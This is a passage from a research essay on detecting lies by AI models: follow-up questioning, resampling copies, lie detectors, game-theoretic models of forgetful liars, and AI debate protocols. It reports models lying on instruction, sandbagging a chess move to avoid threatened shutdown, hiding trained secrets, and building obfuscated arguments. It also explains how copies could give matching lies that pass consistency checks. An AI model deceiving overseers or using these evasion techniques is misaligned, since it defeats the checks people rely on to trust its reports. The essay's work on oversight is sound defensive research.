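| o1, system prompt | 383 | 349 | 263 | 69% |
| GPT-4o, system prompt | 309 | 226 | 198 | 64% |
| o1-preview, user's message | 178 | 83 | 50 | 28% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, system prompt | 543 | 46 | 24 | 4% |
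| Gemini 1.5 Pro, user's message | 544 | 39 | 23 | 4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, user's message | 547 | 44 | 22 | 4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, system prompt | 463 | 34 | 16 | 3% |

After one follow-up question, o1 therefore contradicted about 30% of its lies, and Gemini and Llama contradicted about 96% of theirs. These rates overestimate how often a user would notice, because the researchers already knew the right answers and compared every pair of replies. A user who didn't know that the first answer was false might accept both.

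Gemini and Llama lied most often at first, on 80% to 99% of the questions, but were the worst at keeping it up. They may have been unable to build on a false answer, and Vaugrante and colleagues suggest that multi-step reasoning was too hard for them. They may also have lost track of the instruction to lie during the unrelated task. None of the models had anything to lose by dropping the lie. OpenAI's o1 refused to lie when the instruction came from the user, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet either refused or announced that it was about to deceive.

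These models date from 2024, and their successors are far more capable, so the percentages are out of date. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), people judged a model's claims by questioning it. Many who succeeded used targeted questions to find contradictions, but the researchers warn that this method would probably fail against a competently deceptive model. It would also fail against a model that was consistently mistaken.

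### Measurements from 2026

Few newer studies have measured how long a deception survives questioning. *AgentDecept* (2026), for example, measured how often current models deceived under pressure in tasks that involved using software tools. Its judges found few deceptive runs by GPT-6 Astra and none by Claude Opus 5 among the runs they could decide, while Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest rate.

The best recent evidence on follow-up questions comes from *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute that tested several lie detectors. One of them, which other researchers invented in 2023, asks the model 50 yes-or-no questions unrelated to the suspected lie. It records how strongly the model favours yes over no on each question, and a statistical classifier learns which patterns of 50 numbers tend to follow a lie. None of the answers could contradict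 the lie, so keeping a story consistent doesn't help the model avoid detection.

The researchers scored the detectors by *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared. Guessing scores 0.50. When they told models to lie, detection using unrelated questions had a median score of 0.85, even though half of the instructions included an order to stick to the lie if challenged. When they trained versions of the same models to hide something, the score fell to 0.50. For another detector, they asked the model "did you lie in the last message?" and used its internal activity at the moment it answered, rather than the answer itself. This detector's score fell from 0.81 to 0.65.

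The unrelated questions also did little better than chance when the researchers instructed an untrained model to keep one of the same secrets, so training wasn't the only cause of their failure. The detector that reads internal activity still scored 0.85 in that test, so its lower scores on the trained models were probably due to the training. Testing the questions on models told to lie about trivia may therefore reveal little about how well the questions will work on other lies.

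Across 31 models told to lie, both detectors worked better on more capable models, which goes against the sceptics. Cooney and colleagues caution that they tested only lies told on instruction and trained no model to beat the detectors.

The trick with the books also worked on one of their models, which they had trained to act on the belief that its user was a woman but to deny having any idea of the user's sex. When asked directly, it said it didn't know. When asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French for the user, it used the feminine form of the verb. The slip is no surprise given this training, and in some of their other tests the belief showed only in the model's written reasoning. Still, a checker who already suspects a particular secret can look for a task in which the secret changes the answer.

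### Whether models defend their lies by default

In Anthropic's honesty study, adding a prompt that encouraged honesty raised the share of honest answers after training from 52% to 65%. Wang and colleagues also tried to detect lies by showing a model a transcript of its own conversation and asking whether it contained false statements. With no special training, the models ranked a random lie as more suspicious than a random truthful answer 82% of the time. The best version used a model trained for honesty and reached 88%.

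This worked even for models that researchers had trained to lie. These models would tell the lie they had learned, but often identified it as false when asked about the transcript separately. Wang and colleagues take this as some evidence that coherent deception, where a model maintains its lies across many settings, may not easily arise by default.

The researchers' caveat matters more for cross-examination than their result does. They had trained these models to lie but not to defend their lies coherently under follow-up questions, and they say they made little effort to build models that might. A model rewarded for withstanding such questions might do much better, and the fall to 0.50 at the AI Security Institute shows how much training can change.

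Quoting the transcript back to the model worked better than asking it, in the same conversation, whether its last answer was false. A model may be more likely to find fault with quoted text than with something it has just said, and a fresh copy of the model has no earlier answer to stay consistent with.

### Choosing the questions

Indirect questions are the better choice when the checker has a specific suspicion. In *RogueAI* (2026), players questioned two AI agents to find out which was deceptive. Those who accused an agent at least once were right 50.6% of the time, compared with 60.2% for the others. The accusations may not have caused the difference, since players who were already struggling to tell the agents apart may have been more likely to make them. Even so, an accusation reveals the suspicion to the agent, and an honest agent and a liar will both deny it. Most players asked both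 agents nearly the same questions, but doing so made no significant difference to their accuracy.

The order of the questions determines how much a liar must commit to before it learns what evidence the checker has. The user should ask how long each group of tests took, and only then mention the log. If the agent knows about the log first, it can decline to give times or make its story fit. Otherwise, it may give a figure that the log contradicts.

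*PICon* (2026), which tests AI systems that play invented people, uses a similar chain of questions. When one of these people mentions a job, an AI questioner asks for the company's name, the job title, the manager's name, the office's location and the route to work. Each answer narrows what the next one can be, and some can be looked up. The questioner also watches for vagueness and for phrases such as "my profile says".

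Asking more questions catches more lies, but honest models also contradict themselves. Researchers from the Rochester Institute of Technology and Georgia Tech asked chatbots more than 40,000 questions about films and novels. RIT's *Research reveals which popular generative AI chatbots lie* reports that every model sometimes contradicted its own earlier statements, and that some were easily swayed by a user's nudges.

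Suppose each question exposes 31% of the remaining lies, as one follow-up did for o1, and also makes 5% of honest models look dishonest. The 5% is only an illustration.

| Questions asked | Lies caught | Honest reports rejected | Share of rejected reports that are honest, if one report in ten is a lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 5% | 59% |
| 5 | 84% | 23% | 71% |

After five questions, an honest report passes 77% of the time and a false one 16%, so the model still does better by being honest. But the checker rejects nearly a quarter of honest reports. In practice, more than 16% of false reports would probably pass, because a lie that survives one question is likely to be better made than average. A checker can reject fewer honest reports by treating a contradiction as a reason to look at the records instead of as proof of a lie.

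Pressing a model harder is a poor substitute for asking a better question, because models sometimes give up correct answers under pressure. In *Knowledge After Collapse* (2026), researchers took questions that models had answered correctly in two different wordings, then contradicted the models, insisted and appealed to authority. They collected 167 conversations in which a model adopted the false answer. Wang and colleagues saw something similar when they let a model continue the conversation after giving its solution to a maths problem. The model conceded an error in 77% of the cases where its solution was wrong, but also in 40% of the cases where its solution was right.

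Questioning can fail without warning, because a well-made false account has no more contradictions than a true one. To detect this failure, a checker can mix in reports it knows to be true or false and see whether its questioning leads it to reject the false ones more often. The known false reports have to resemble the lies it is worried about. If a checker had tried the 50 unrelated questions only on models told to lie, it would have trusted a method that was no better than guessing on models trained to lie.

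The transcript can also show signs that the questioning has failed. If the model's written reasoning describes what the questions are for, their purpose is no longer hidden. If its answers are detailed where the checker has no records and vague where it does, their consistency is little evidence that they are true. Some liars offer no details at all. In the interrogations that *Spilling the Beans* (2025) describes, a model with a hidden objective almost always denied outright having one. A flat denial gives the checker no details to compare, however many times it asks.

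## Asking again when the system has no record of its answer

During cross-examination, a lying model still has the transcript of its earlier answers. Resampling removes that record by starting a new conversation each time. The checker supplies the same materials (for the coding agent, the project and its log) and asks again, perhaps five or ten times. The answers can differ even when the wording is identical, because a language model normally picks each token at random from the likely candidates. A setting called the *temperature* controls how often it picks the less likely ones. The checker can also reword the question each time. It then compares the answers by meaning, so that "eight minutes" and "480 seconds" count as the same.

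When copies of a system have no record of its earlier answer, a lie stays consistent only if each copy arrives at it independently. Asking again is therefore a useful check only if the first conversation left no record that later copies can read. An agent that can edit files might have written "all tests pass" in the project's change history, where every later copy would find the claim. The copies also need enough evidence to answer honestly. Without the log, honest copies could only guess, and their answers would differ too.

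### A liar who forgets the first answer

Police do something similar when they ask a suspect to tell a story twice. In *Communication with forgetful liars*, the economist Jehiel (2021) worked out how a suspect should behave if he forgets his lies but not the truth. Jehiel's 2019 working paper of the same title gives the full model.

The suspect knows how innocent he is, on a scale from 0 (fully guilty) to 1 (fully innocent), and twice reports a number on that scale. He remembers his first report if it was true but forgets it if it was a lie, although he still knows the truth. The investigator hears both reports and forms her best estimate of his innocence, which he wants to be as high as possible. If he contradicts himself in a way she had no reason to expect, her estimate is 0. He also has a very slight preference for honesty, so he tells the truth when he has nothing to gain from lying.

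At the second interview, a liar has to guess which lie he told at the first. Jehiel assumes that suspects are rarely in this position and don't know their own habits. They do know which lies other suspects have told, because investigators expose some of them. The liar therefore supposes that he told one of the usual lies, and judges how likely each one is by how often other suspects tell it.

Jehiel looks for *equilibria*, situations in which neither side would gain by behaving differently. He finds that if suspects use *pure strategies*, meaning that equally innocent suspects always make the same reports, then in equilibrium either nobody lies or every liar tells the same lie. This is because all liars have the same belief about what they said first and want the same thing, so they choose the same second report. A suspect who first told a different lie would contradict himself. If there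 are lies, the guiltiest suspects tell the common one, and everyone above a certain level of innocence tells the truth. Jehiel calls the equilibrium without lies fragile because it requires a suspect who lied to believe that he had falsely claimed to be fully guilty.

Suppose there are 11 equally likely levels of innocence (0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1) and the common lie is "fully innocent". Suspects at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 tell it. When the investigator hears it twice, she knows that it came from one of those four or from someone who really is innocent, and the average of the five is 0.32. A suspect at 0.3 gains slightly by lying, while a suspect at 0.4 would lose. The same calculation with more levels gives these results:

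| Levels of innocence | Share of suspects who lie | Investigator's estimate after hearing "fully innocent" twice |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 36% | 0.32 |
| 101 | 13% | 0.13 |
| 1,001 | 4% | 0.04 |

Finer grading brings out nearly the whole truth because a lie is credible only to the extent that honest people make the same report. With 1,001 levels, only one suspect in 1,001 is honestly at the top. If everyone below 0.5 also claimed the top level, the average claimant would be at about 0.25, and the investigator would estimate that level for all of them. Suspects between 0.25 and 0.5 would then do better to tell the truth, which would lower the average again, and so on until almost nobody gained by lying. With a single interview and nothing to forget, the same suspects would reveal nothing.

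The suspect who really is fully innocent loses out, because his true report is also the common lie and so gets an estimate of 0.04. Such suspects are very rare in the model, but for the coding agent, "all the tests ran" is probably the most common honest report. That makes the same lie quite credible, and a checker that distrusted the report would reject a lot of good work. Jehiel's model therefore supports asking the same detailed questions about running times that suit cross-examination, because any particular honest answer to them is rare.

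### Lies that need no record

Nobody contradicts himself in these pure-strategy equilibria. The investigator learns the truth because suspects fear a contradiction, and because she gives little weight to the report she knows liars usually give. In other equilibria, liars choose at random among several lies and sometimes contradict themselves, and a contradiction leaves the liar worse off.

An automatic checker may lack the investigator's judgement. Jehiel considers an investigator who commits in advance to believing "fully innocent" whenever she hears it twice. Every suspect can then say it twice, so she learns nothing. A grader that accepts any report on which two copies agree follows the same rule. If every copy of the coding agent tends to claim that all the tests ran, the grader will accept the claim every time, and no copy needs a record of having made it.

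The second way to manage without a record is to work the lie out again from the facts. Jehiel's result depends on suspects not knowing how their own lies vary with their guilt. If they do know, a suspect at 0.1 can always claim 0.9, a suspect at 0.2 can always claim 0.8, and so on. A suspect who forgets his first report can then work it out again from his true level. An investigator who hears 0.9 can't tell a guilty suspect from an innocent one. She settles on 0.5 after this and every other report, so finer grading no longer helps her.

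A language model is closer to this second kind of liar. Its copies have the same weights, so they have the same tendencies when they see the same materials. Suppose the log shows that half of the tests took 4 minutes 10 seconds. A copy making up a running time for all of them can double the figure and report 8 minutes 20 seconds, and so can the next copy. An arbitrary number will probably change between conversations, but one that follows from an obvious rule may stay the same. A more capable model is more likely to find such a rule, and could also reason about what another copy would say. Whether the model matches its answers on purpose makes little difference to the checker.

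Jehiel's last variation offers a partial remedy. Guilt now has two parts, A and B, and a liar remembers the total he claimed but forgets how he divided it. If the second interview always covers part A, he can always claim zero for A and put the whole false total into B. If the investigator picks the part at random, this trick fails, and the only lie that survives in pure strategies divides the total equally, so that his answer is the same for either part. A checker can likewise ask the first copy for a full breakdown of running times, then ask each new copy about one randomly chosen group of tests. An even split would stand out if the groups differ in size. Random questions don't help if the copies can work out each group's time from the log.

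### Whether deceptive answers are less stable

Resampling would be a stronger test for lies if models repeated lies less consistently than truths for some reason other than memory. *Think Before You Lie* (Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence that they do. The researchers gave models dilemmas in which honesty is penalized. In one, a manager praises an employee for a teammate's analysis, and correcting the mistake means losing a raise of between $1,000 and $100,000. The model chooses between an honest option and a deceptive one, labelled A and B. The researchers wrote some of the dilemmas for a new dataset, DoubleBind, and adapted others from an existing one, DailyDilemmas, by adding such penalties.

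The researchers tested six open models from the Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and Olmo 3 families, with 4 to 30 billion weights. They also ran Gemini 3 Flash on the main question, whether reasoning changes the answer. Each model either answered at once or first reasoned in writing, in some runs for a set number of sentences between 1 and 64. When they answered at once, the models favoured the honest option about 80% of the time, and less often when honesty meant giving up more. Reasoning made them more honest, and longer reasoning generally had a larger effect. Studies tend to find that people, by contrast, are more honest under time pressure.

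Yuan and colleagues then disturbed the answers in three ways:

- They reworded the dilemma, changing words, punctuation and the order of the options.
- They sampled five separate runs of reasoning at a temperature of 1.0 and compared the first answer with the other four.
- They added random noise to the model's internal activity at every step of writing, at 2% of the activity's normal size.

In each test they measured the *flip rate*, the share of answers that switched between honest and deceptive. They charted the rates and reported that honest answers flipped very rarely under rewording, while "a substantial portion" of deceptive ones became honest. Resampling and noise produced the same asymmetry. They concluded that deception is *metastable*, meaning it lasts only until something disturbs it, and that reasoning makes models more honest partly by moving them out of these unstable states.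 The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Surprising Link Between AI Reasoning and Honesty* summarises the finding as "honesty is robust, deception is fragile" and suggests that businesses design their systems to take advantage of this difference.

A simpler explanation is that deceptive answers were rarer. Suppose a model answers 1,000 dilemmas twice and is honest in 800 of them each time. The same number of answers must have switched from honest to deceptive as from deceptive to honest. If 100 switched each way, 12.5% of the honest answers flipped and 50% of the deceptive ones. If every answer were an independent draw, 160 would switch each way, and the flip rates would be 20% and 80%. The deceptive flip rate is four times the honest one however many answers switch. The ratio would be higher after reasoning, when the models are honest more often.

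The same arithmetic applies to the resampling test, because all five runs come from the same model and the same prompt, so their overall share of honest answers can differ only by chance. The test's asymmetry is therefore not evidence that deception is fragile in any sense other than being less common. Rewording and noise could provide such evidence if they raised the overall share of honest answers, which the flip rate doesn't measure. The noise result is also weaker in the paper's appendix, where noise had no significant effect when models answered at once, except for one model on one dataset. Yuan and colleagues suggest that noise has to build up over many steps. But noise at every step also changes the text of the reasoning, so part of its effect may be the same as that of drawing another sample.

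Two other measurements deal with rarity better. In the first, the researchers interrupted the model's reasoning after each sentence and made it answer at that point. They used only cases where the immediate answer and the final answer differed, with equal numbers ending in honesty and in deception. In the smallest Gemma model, runs of honest answers were longer than runs of deceptive ones, even when the final answer was deceptive. The answers that models eventually discarded came in similarly short runs, whether honest or deceptive.

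The equal numbers mean that honest stretches can't be longer only because more runs end honestly, but they don't control for the model's general leaning. Honest and deceptive stretches alternate within a run, so longer honest stretches mean that the model favoured honesty at more of the interruptions. This still shows a pull towards honesty during the reasoning, but the evidence comes from one small model on one dataset.

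The second measurement is the strongest reply. Yuan and colleagues took pairs of runs that gave the same answer, using as many deceptive pairs as honest ones. They recorded the model's internal state just before each answer, moved in small steps from one state to the other, and checked whether the model still ranked that answer highest at every step. In the 12-billion-weight Gemma model, it did so for all 192 honest pairs and for 161 of the deceptive pairs (84%). In Olmo, the figures were 100% and 50%. In the two smallest models, every pair passed, but adding a lot of noise produced a gap between honest and deceptive pairs. With the noise, 172 of 192 honest pairs and 164 of 192 deceptive pairs passed in Qwen, a difference that could easily be chance. In the smallest Gemma model, the figures were 310 and 286 out of 315, which is harder to attribute to chance. This is evidence that deceptive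 answers occupy narrower regions inside some models, and it doesn't depend on those answers being rarer. The size of the effect varies greatly across the four models.

Even a clear result would be weak evidence about sustained deception. A model that recommends accepting undeserved praise is answering the user's question openly, so it has no lie of its own to maintain, and it faces no follow-up questions. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that they measured recommendations, which may differ from what a model would do under pressure. In one run they print, a babysitter has given a vegetarian couple's child a chicken sandwich. The model warns that a lie "often requires maintaining a web of deception", then advises the babysitter to claim that she ate it herself.

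### Invented details and settled lies

It helps a checker to distinguish details that a model makes up afresh each time from a false answer that it gives every time. Researchers have studied both while trying to detect ordinary mistakes. SelfCheckGPT samples several answers to the same question and measures how much they differ. Another method, *semantic entropy*, first groups the answers by meaning. The entropy is the sum of −*p* ln *p* over all the groups, where *p* is the share of answers in each group. Ten answers that all agree score 0, an even split between two meanings scores 0.69, and ten answers with different meanings score 2.30. *Self-Attention as Transport* (2026) notes that comparing samples works for arbitrary inventions but misses mistakes that the model makes consistently.

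A single lie can combine a habitual claim with an invented detail, as when the coding agent says that every test passed and makes up a running time. The checker should therefore resample the supporting details as well as the main claim.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how badly semantic entropy does on consistent mistakes. They asked trivia and science questions and sampled 15 extra answers to each. They counted a mistake as self-consistent only if all 15 meant the same as the model's original wrong answer. They scored each detection method by the chance that it would rate a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random right one, so guessing scores 0.50. Semantic entropy scored between 0.82 and 0.92 on mistakes that varied, but between 0.36 and 0.54 on self-consistent ones. A score below 0.50 means the method tends to rate the mistakes as less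 suspicious than the right answers, which makes sense, because these mistakes never vary and some right answers do.

The method had fewer inconsistencies to detect in larger models. Across Qwen models of 3 to 72 billion weights and Llama models of 1 to 70 billion, the number of mistakes that varied between samples fell sharply with size, while the number that stayed consistent held level or rose slightly. If lies follow the same pattern, a more capable system will contradict itself less often across samples without becoming more truthful.

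Training can also turn varying answers into settled ones. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared five base models, which have only learned to predict text, with versions further trained to act as assistants. On about 22,000 factual questions, the assistants gave a probability of at least 95% to 10 to 35 times as many wrong answers as the base models did. When the researchers sampled ten more answers to each question that had produced one of these wrong answers, all ten repeated the same false answer in 68.4% of cases. Semantic entropy separated right answers from wrong ones with a score of 0.78 for base models and 0.51 for assistants.

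The 68.4% applies only to mistakes that were already very confident, which one would expect to repeat. Most of the assistants' mistakes were less confident. In the Mistral model, only about one in ten reached the 95% level. The fall to 0.51 is harder to dismiss, although all the models in this study are small (7 to 14 billion weights).

These studies examined errors, and the models may have believed what they wrote. But the checker sees only how much the answers vary, so it can't distinguish a lie that a model always tells from a mistake that it always makes. Rewarding a model for one particular false account would probably make that account similarly consistent. If each copy independently tells the same lie 95% of the time, five copies will all tell it 77% of the time, and ten copies 60% of the time. If each copy tells it 99.9% of the time, ten copies will all tell it 99% of the time, so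 taking more samples does little to expose a lie this consistent.

When the copies disagree, taking the majority answer would be a mistake with a model that lies more often than not. Checking the log is safer, as it is after a contradiction under cross-examination.

Consistent mistakes tend to differ between models. Tan and colleagues found that only 9.6% of one Qwen model's self-consistent mistakes were also self-consistent mistakes for a large Llama model. Asking a different model can therefore expose a consistent mistake about science or trivia. Asking a different model about an agent's report on its own work helps only if that model has access to the evidence.

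### Giving the copies different reasons to lie

A settled lie may still depend on what the model stands to gain, and a checker can vary that incentive between copies of the model. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, used this idea to collect lies for research. They asked a model a question in a neutral setting to record what it believed, then asked again under pressure and looked for a contradiction. In one example, a model playing chess finds the winning move when the prompt describes it as a strong player. When it is told that a rating above 1,200 means permanent shutdown, it picks a worse move in the same position and stands by it when asked to reconsider.

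If every sample is taken under the threat, the model might produce the worse move every time. Comparing its answers with those of a copy that hasn't been threatened works because that copy has no reason to hide its ability. For the coding agent, the checker could give a new copy the same log, say that another team produced it, and ask whether all the tests ran. The new copy would have a reason to lie only if it recognised the work as its own.

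Comparing answers across settings also produces false alarms. Hopkins and colleagues first labelled certain changes of answer as lies, then had GPT-5 review the cases with full information, which changed about a quarter of the labels. The problem was worst for *sycophancy*, in which a model changes its answer to agree with the user. Adding a hint about the user's opinion sometimes changed the answer at random, towards the opinion or away from it, and the first method counted every change towards it as sycophancy. A prompt that gives the model a role to play may also change what it believes, so two conflicting answers could both be sincere.

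A checker can estimate how much of the change is random by asking several copies in each setting and counting changes in both directions. If 12 answers in 100 move towards the answer that benefits the model and 10 move away from it, the pressure probably had little effect. If 12 move towards it and none move away, chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

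## Having a second AI cross-examine the first

Follow-up questions and resampling work only if the checker knows what to ask. In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed having a second AI, as capable as the first, work that out. In their scheme, *AI safety via debate*, two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a human or a weaker model decides who wins. Only one debater can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. The scheme is mainly a training method. If honest arguments win more often, training on the results should make models more honest.

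Cross-examination depends on the premise that a lie is harder to defend than to refute, since the liar has to defend every part of its story and an opponent only has to disprove one. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a coding agent that submits a large change to a program. A second agent claims that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first agent traces the function step by step, and the second disputes a step that calls a software library. The first cites the library's documentation, and the second replies that the documentation is for a different version from the one installed. A human can quickly check which version is installed without understanding the rest of the code.

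### Questioning an earlier copy

Debates between people were harder to narrow down. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes research at OpenAI in late 2019 in which people argued for right and wrong answers to tricky physics questions. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes. The early debates were unreliable even when very able judges spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters dodged questions, pretended not to understand them and steered the discussion away from their weak points. When the team made each round focus on one disputed claim, dishonest debaters exploited ambiguous words instead.

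One of the team's examples concerns prime numbers. There are four primes up to 10, namely 2, 3, 5 and 7, but a dishonest debater says there are five. It could argue that there are three primes up to 5 and two more "between 5 and 10". The first claim is true. The second depends on whether "between 5 and 10" includes 5:

- If it does, the two primes are 5 and 7, so the claim is true, but the total counts 5 twice.
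- If it doesn't, the only prime is 7, so the claim is false.

The liar can wait to see what its opponent attacks. If the opponent disputes the second claim, the liar says it meant to include 5. If the opponent disputes the addition, the liar says it meant to leave 5 out.

The team's cross-examination rule prevents this. A debater may question a copy of its opponent, saved when the opponent made the claim, and quote the answer to the judge. The copy doesn't know what has happened since, so it can't fit its answer to the attack. The honest debater asks whether "between 5 and 10" includes 5, then disputes the addition if the copy says yes or the second claim if it says no. It can also ask the question about ten times and show the judge any contradiction. If the copy refuses to answer, the honest debater can quote the refusal if the liar relies on the claim later.

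A checker that only compares answers, as in resampling, will pass a liar whose copies all agree. In a debate, the copies' agreement establishes what the liar meant, so the opponent can attack whichever part of the argument is false under that meaning.

Barnes and colleagues thought the rule helped in practice, but they had to approximate it because nobody can copy a person. One substitute was to replay the debate from an earlier round whenever an answer surprised the other side. They also suspected that the game has no stable way to play. A debater does better when its copies agree with one another but its opponent, which may be a copy of the same model, can't predict them. This could make training erratic.

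### Why copies help with harder questions

Computer scientists classify problems by the resources needed to solve them. The 2018 proposal showed that debate can settle any problem in a class called PSPACE, which a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. ("Moderate" means that the memory grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.)

Suppose a liar gives the wrong result for a computation with a billion steps. The honest debater asks the liar what the computer's memory contained halfway through. Because the starting point is right and the result is wrong, at least one half must contain an error. The honest debater picks that half, asks about its midpoint, and repeats the process. After about 30 rounds, only one step remains, and the judge can check it. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves that, for a closely related class of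 problems, the number of bits of the debate the judge needs to read grows only with the logarithm of the question's length.

This method fails if the memory is too large to write out in the debate. The liar can then describe the midpoint only loosely, which is the "between 5 and 10" trick on a much larger scale. Some states that fit the description follow from the start, and others lead to the false result, but there may be no state that does both.

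Cross-examination lets the honest debater question copies of the liar, saved at the start of the debate, about one bit of the memory at a time. The copies don't know which bits will matter, so they must either answer as if they all had the same complete record in mind or contradict one another. The honest debater can therefore argue as if the liar had written out the whole record, although nobody ever reads it.

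In theory, this extends debate to NEXP, the class of questions where a "yes" answer has a step-by-step proof, which can be exponentially long. NEXP contains PSPACE, and computer scientists believe it is larger but have not proved it.

Both results assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power. The honest debater has to know which half of a computation contains the error, and for long arguments a real system may have no way to find out.

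### False arguments that neither side can fault

A year later, Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* that dishonest debaters could exploit this limit. They call the result an *obfuscated argument*, a long argument for a false conclusion in which both debaters know there is a flaw but neither can find it.

They illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number whose factors nobody has found. A quick test proves that it has factors without revealing them. A liar who wants to deny this can split the range where the smallest factor must lie in half and claim that neither half contains it. Both debaters know that one of these two claims is false, but the honest debater can't tell which without making progress on finding the factor.

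Cross-examination doesn't help, because every copy of the AI being questioned will consistently say that there is no factor in whichever range the opponent names, and all but one of those statements will be true. If an argument splits in two ten times, it ends in 1,024 small claims. If only one is false and the honest debater has to guess at each split, it has a 1 in 1,024 chance of reaching the false claim.

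Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would fool a judge, because the honest debater could explain that testing for factors is much easier than finding them. But they could construct obfuscated arguments for every physics question they had been studying. The liar starts with a claim that sounds relevant, would support the false answer, and has about a 50% chance of being true even if that answer is wrong. It supports this claim with another of the same kind, and so on until it is either defending something true or has assumed enough false things to support its answer easily.

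A liar that uses an obfuscated argument avoids most of the work of keeping its story consistent. It knows that its conclusion is false but not which step is false, so it has no particular fact to hide. It can answer questions about each step much as an honest debater would.

The judge can't simply reject long arguments, because honest ones can be long too. Barnes and Christiano mapped out two honest arguments, and each had about 30 claims when it was less than half complete. A judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater on one of the final claims. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate is reliable only when an argument is small enough for someone to find a single flaw, or robust enough that only many flaws could overturn it.

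### Asking for probabilities instead of flaws

Brown-Cohen and colleagues respond with *prover-estimator debate*, in which the opponent doesn't have to find the flaw. One debater, the prover, divides its argument into subclaims. The other, the estimator, estimates how likely each subclaim is to be true. The prover then picks a subclaim and marks its estimate as too high or too low. In the next round, the prover divides that subclaim into smaller ones, and the estimator assigns probabilities to them. The prover earns a reward if these new probabilities differ from the old estimate in the direction it chose, and loses if they differ in the other direction. In the last round, a human judges the remaining claim directly.

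Suppose the prover offers ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither side knows which. The estimator can say that each has a 90% chance of being true and that the argument as a whole fails. If the prover picks a subclaim at random, says that 90% is too low, and a human then checks it, the prover gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so on average it gains nothing. Under the old rules, the same argument would usually have won because the opponent couldn't point to the flaw.

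But an estimator can also treat a true argument this way. If all ten subclaims are true and the conclusion needs every one of them, a dishonest estimator can give each a 90% chance and say the argument fails. The prover can then show only that each estimate was slightly wrong. Honest provers are therefore sure to win only with *stable* arguments, in which small changes to the subclaims' probabilities can't greatly change the conclusion's probability.

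The paper measures this with a number, ρ. If each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the chance that the conclusion changes must be at most ρε. For example, if two-thirds of studies find that a drug works, a quarter of those positive studies would have to be wrong to remove the majority, so ρ is 4. An argument with 100 steps that all have to be right has a ρ of 100, because a 1% chance of error at each step could make it certain that at least one step is wrong.

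A low ρ also makes training faster. Ignoring constant factors, the number of debates needed for a useful training signal is ρ raised to the power of the number of rounds. With five rounds, that is about 1,000 debates if ρ is 4 and 100,000 if ρ is 10.

The protocol makes obfuscated lies less likely to pass, but it also rejects true reports that rest on delicate arguments. A coding agent could support "the code works" with many overlapping tests, so no single test matters much. The agent would do worse if it relied on a chain of reasoning in which every step has to be right.

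Nobody has proved that the true answers people care about usually have stable arguments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that computers could check mathematical proofs, which depend on every step, and that debate could be used for claims based on many pieces of evidence. Their guarantee also covers average rewards over many questions rather than the verdict in each debate.

The proof shows that a good estimator exists but not how to build one, because its construction uses the correct answers. Developers would have to rely on training to find it. The proof's limit on the estimator's computation also grows very quickly with the number of subclaims per round, by a factor of about a billion at ten subclaims. An earlier version of the paper had an error in its main theorem, caused by the definition of stability. The July 2026 version corrects it.

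Guan and Hou describe *When Debate Fails* as the first complete test of the protocol with language models trained with reinforcement learning. They matched the rewards to the theory's assumptions but still report that the incentives failed.

### Do truthful debaters win more often?

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recount in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* that experiments before 2025 gave mixed results. In 2022, short debates didn't help people answer hard reading questions. In 2023 and 2024, debate helped when the debaters could quote from a text that the judge couldn't see, but it didn't help consistently when the judge had the same information as the debaters. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported that training models to win debates could make judges more accurate.

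Carro and colleagues had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate pairs of statements, one true and one false, about little-known technologies. Each copy wrote three arguments of up to 100 words. The judges were people without expertise in the subject, who chose a statement before and after reading the debate. The researchers arranged for about half of them to start with a false belief about the general topic. The judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI argued for one of the statements and answered the judge's questions, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

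The people who read debates happened to start out less accurate, so they finished only about nine percentage points ahead of the other group. The false side still won 42% of the debates, far from the 90% accuracy the OpenAI team wanted.

AI judges gave less consistent results. Without any instruction about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4% after reading debates. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this could be due to chance. The small model Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

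The researchers also had three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discuss their verdicts. A copy that was alone in holding the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, compared with 17.7% for a copy that was alone in holding the wrong answer. Carro and colleagues suggest that this could challenge the premise that lying is harder than refuting a lie. But it is weak evidence about debaters, because the copies were acting as judges, the researchers had told them what to believe, and the pattern reversed when the panel contained different models.

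A debater assigned to defend a false statement may also believe it, in which case it isn't lying. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) compared the positions models argued with their earlier beliefs on subjective questions. Models were more persuasive when they argued for what they believed, but their arguments against their beliefs were rated higher for quality, especially for clarity and relevance. The questions had no right answers, so the difference in persuasiveness is evidence that sincerity gives an advantage, but not that truth does.

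In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) let the debaters choose their own positions. One model solved a programming problem or a visual puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The researchers compared this with letting the first model defend its solution without a critic. They scored the judge using *macro-F1*, which ranges from 0 to 100 and gives equal weight to how well the judge identifies correct and incorrect solutions.

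| Debaters | Judge | Task | Change in score with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
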